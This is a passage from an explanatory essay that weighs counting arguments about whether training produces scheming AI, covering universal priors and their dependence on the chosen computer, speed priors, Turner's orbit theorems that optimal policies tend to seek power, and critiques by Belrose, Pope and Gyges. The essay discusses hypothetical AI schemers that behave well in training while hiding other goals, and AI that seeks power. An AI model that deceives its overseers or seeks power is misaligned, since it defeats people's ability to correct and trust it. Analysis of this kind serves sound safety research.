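Here no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total probability at or below 1. Outputs with short programs get high probabilities, so the prior favours simplicity.

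The probabilities depend on the chosen computer. If computer U can simulate computer V after reading a fixed sequence of c bits, every output is at least 2⁻ᶜ times as probable on U as on V. Two universal computers can each simulate the other, so their probabilities agree up to a constant factor, but that factor can be very large.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller gives the example of a string s of a million random bits. On an ordinary universal computer, s almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so its probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second computer outputs s if the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise passes the remaining bits to the ordinary computer. This second computer is also universal, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

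The second computer seems artificial, and Müller tried to express this mathematically. That computer can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate it. He therefore considered a random walk among universal computers, in which each random bit can turn the current computer into another one that it imitates. If the share of time the walk spends at each computer converged to a fixed distribution, computers that are hard to imitate would get little weight. One could then average the universal prior over all computers.

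Müller proved that no such distribution exists on the set of all universal computers. He constructed an infinite sequence of computers in which each turns into the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can follow the sequence forever. A symmetry leads to the same conclusion. Relabeling the outputs of every computer doesn't change how the computers imitate each other, so any fixed distribution would give equal probability to infinitely many strings. This is impossible for a reason similar to the one that rules out a uniform measure on a function space.

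The random walk does settle on some smaller sets of computers. But relabelling the outputs turns each of these sets into another with the same properties, so none is the uniquely natural choice. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the computer will face this problem.

The choice of computer often matters less as data accumulate, because the data eventually outweigh a constant factor. But a schemer and a model with the intended goal can behave identically throughout training, in which case no amount of training data changes the odds between them. We could even build a universal computer that runs a particular well-intentioned model if the first bit of its input is 0, and another that does the same for a schemer. Each computer would give its model a probability of more than 1/2 before training, and if that model fit the data perfectly, training could only raise the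 probability.

A prior can also penalise programs that take a long time to run. Such a "speed prior" would tend to count against schemers, because their extra reasoning takes time. The result therefore depends on whether the prior penalises program length or running time, as well as on the choice of computer. Belrose mainly objects that all such priors describe idealised learning procedures that work very differently from gradient descent, so conclusions drawn from them may not apply to trained networks.

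### "Most" reward functions

Alexander Turner and colleagues give "most" a precise meaning without putting a measure on an infinite space. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) concerns reward functions, which assign a number to each state an agent can reach. Permuting a reward function exchanges these numbers among the states. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls the set of all permuted versions the reward function's orbit.

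Suppose an agent can go left, to outcome A, or right, where it can choose between outcomes B and C. The three outcomes have rewards of 5, 3 and 1 in some order. Each of the six possible orders is a different reward function. A has the highest reward in two of them, so going right is best for the other four. The same is true for any three different numbers, because going right keeps two of the three outcomes available.

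Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with suitable symmetries, at least half of the orbit of every reward function makes it optimal to keep options open or gain power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli show that avoiding a dead end in one small environment is optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit. The share can be much higher when more options are available. They suggest that as few as one in a million reward functions might make it optimal to die immediately in the video game Pac-Man.

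*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls this model "orbital". Each orbit is finite when there are finitely many states, so counting its members is straightforward. There are infinitely many orbits, but the claim holds for every one, so we don't need to decide how to weight them.

We can treat a share of an orbit as a probability only if all members of the orbit are equally likely. They are equally likely if the reward of each state is drawn independently from the same distribution. In the example above, going right would then be best with probability 2/3. But people choose reward functions for a purpose. If designers give A the highest reward 95 per cent of the time, going left is best 95 per cent of the time, even though going right is still best for two thirds of every orbit.

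Permutation mixes reward functions that people might use with many that they would not. For example, it can turn a reward for a tidy room into a reward for an arbitrary set of arrangements, some tidy and some not. The theorems also concern which actions are optimal for a given reward function, so a counting argument about trained networks would need evidence about which reward function, if any, describes a network's behaviour after training.

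### Whether every reasonable measure gives the same answer

One can avoid choosing a measure by claiming that the conclusion holds under every reasonable one. A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay said that most goals differ from human values under any measure that seems reasonable. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* similarly argued that friendly goals take up a very small share of almost any space of possibilities, unless one builds very specific information into the space.

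The commenter's example was a giant language model whose weights are stored as floating-point numbers. There are finitely many such weight settings, so one could count those that produce a superintelligence and ask how many are friendly. But counting each setting equally is again only one measure among many. About half of all finite numbers in the common 32-bit format lie between −1 and 1, although the format extends to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in both directions. A uniform distribution over the real numbers in that range would put less than one part in 10³⁸ of its probability between −1 and 1.

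The post's author replied with an analogy from biology. Of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet evolution often produces intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful. The author accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence, but thinks that evidence gets weaker the further the count is from how training works.

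*Counting Arguments and AI*, by SE Gyges, makes a similar criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that predicts human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods. Gyges compares the book's argument to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to find. Evolution doesn't search at random, and working proteins often resemble each other. Gyges argues that AI development also starts from existing systems and human data, so the size of the space of possible minds matters little.

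These are good reasons to doubt that training resembles a random draw from all possible minds, but they don't establish what training favours instead. Human data contain examples of deception as well as honesty, and a selection process can favour a harmful property as strongly as a useful one.

The claim about reasonable measures needs to specify which measures it includes. It can't include all of them, because if some models that fit the data have P and others don't, we can give P any probability by mixing a distribution over the first group with one over the second. Saying "almost all measures" doesn't help either, since that requires a measure over measures, which the 2026 post calls a counting argument about counting arguments.

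The chosen class must also be consistent with what networks are known to learn. One participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), in which an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Putting the coin in random places in about 2 per cent of training episodes fixed this, although infinitely many other strategies would also have fitted those episodes. A measure that makes such successes extremely unlikely can't be a good model of training.

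Finally, one would have to show that training is close enough to at least one measure in the class. Suppose that, under some measure, only one in a billion of the models that do well lacks P, and that training makes no set of models more than K times as likely as that measure does. The probability that the trained model lacks P is then at most K divided by a billion. If K is a million, this is 0.1 per cent, but if K is a billion or more, the bound allows any probability.

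K can be very large when the measure counts all weight settings equally. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent regularly reached test accuracies that a random interpolating network would almost never have.
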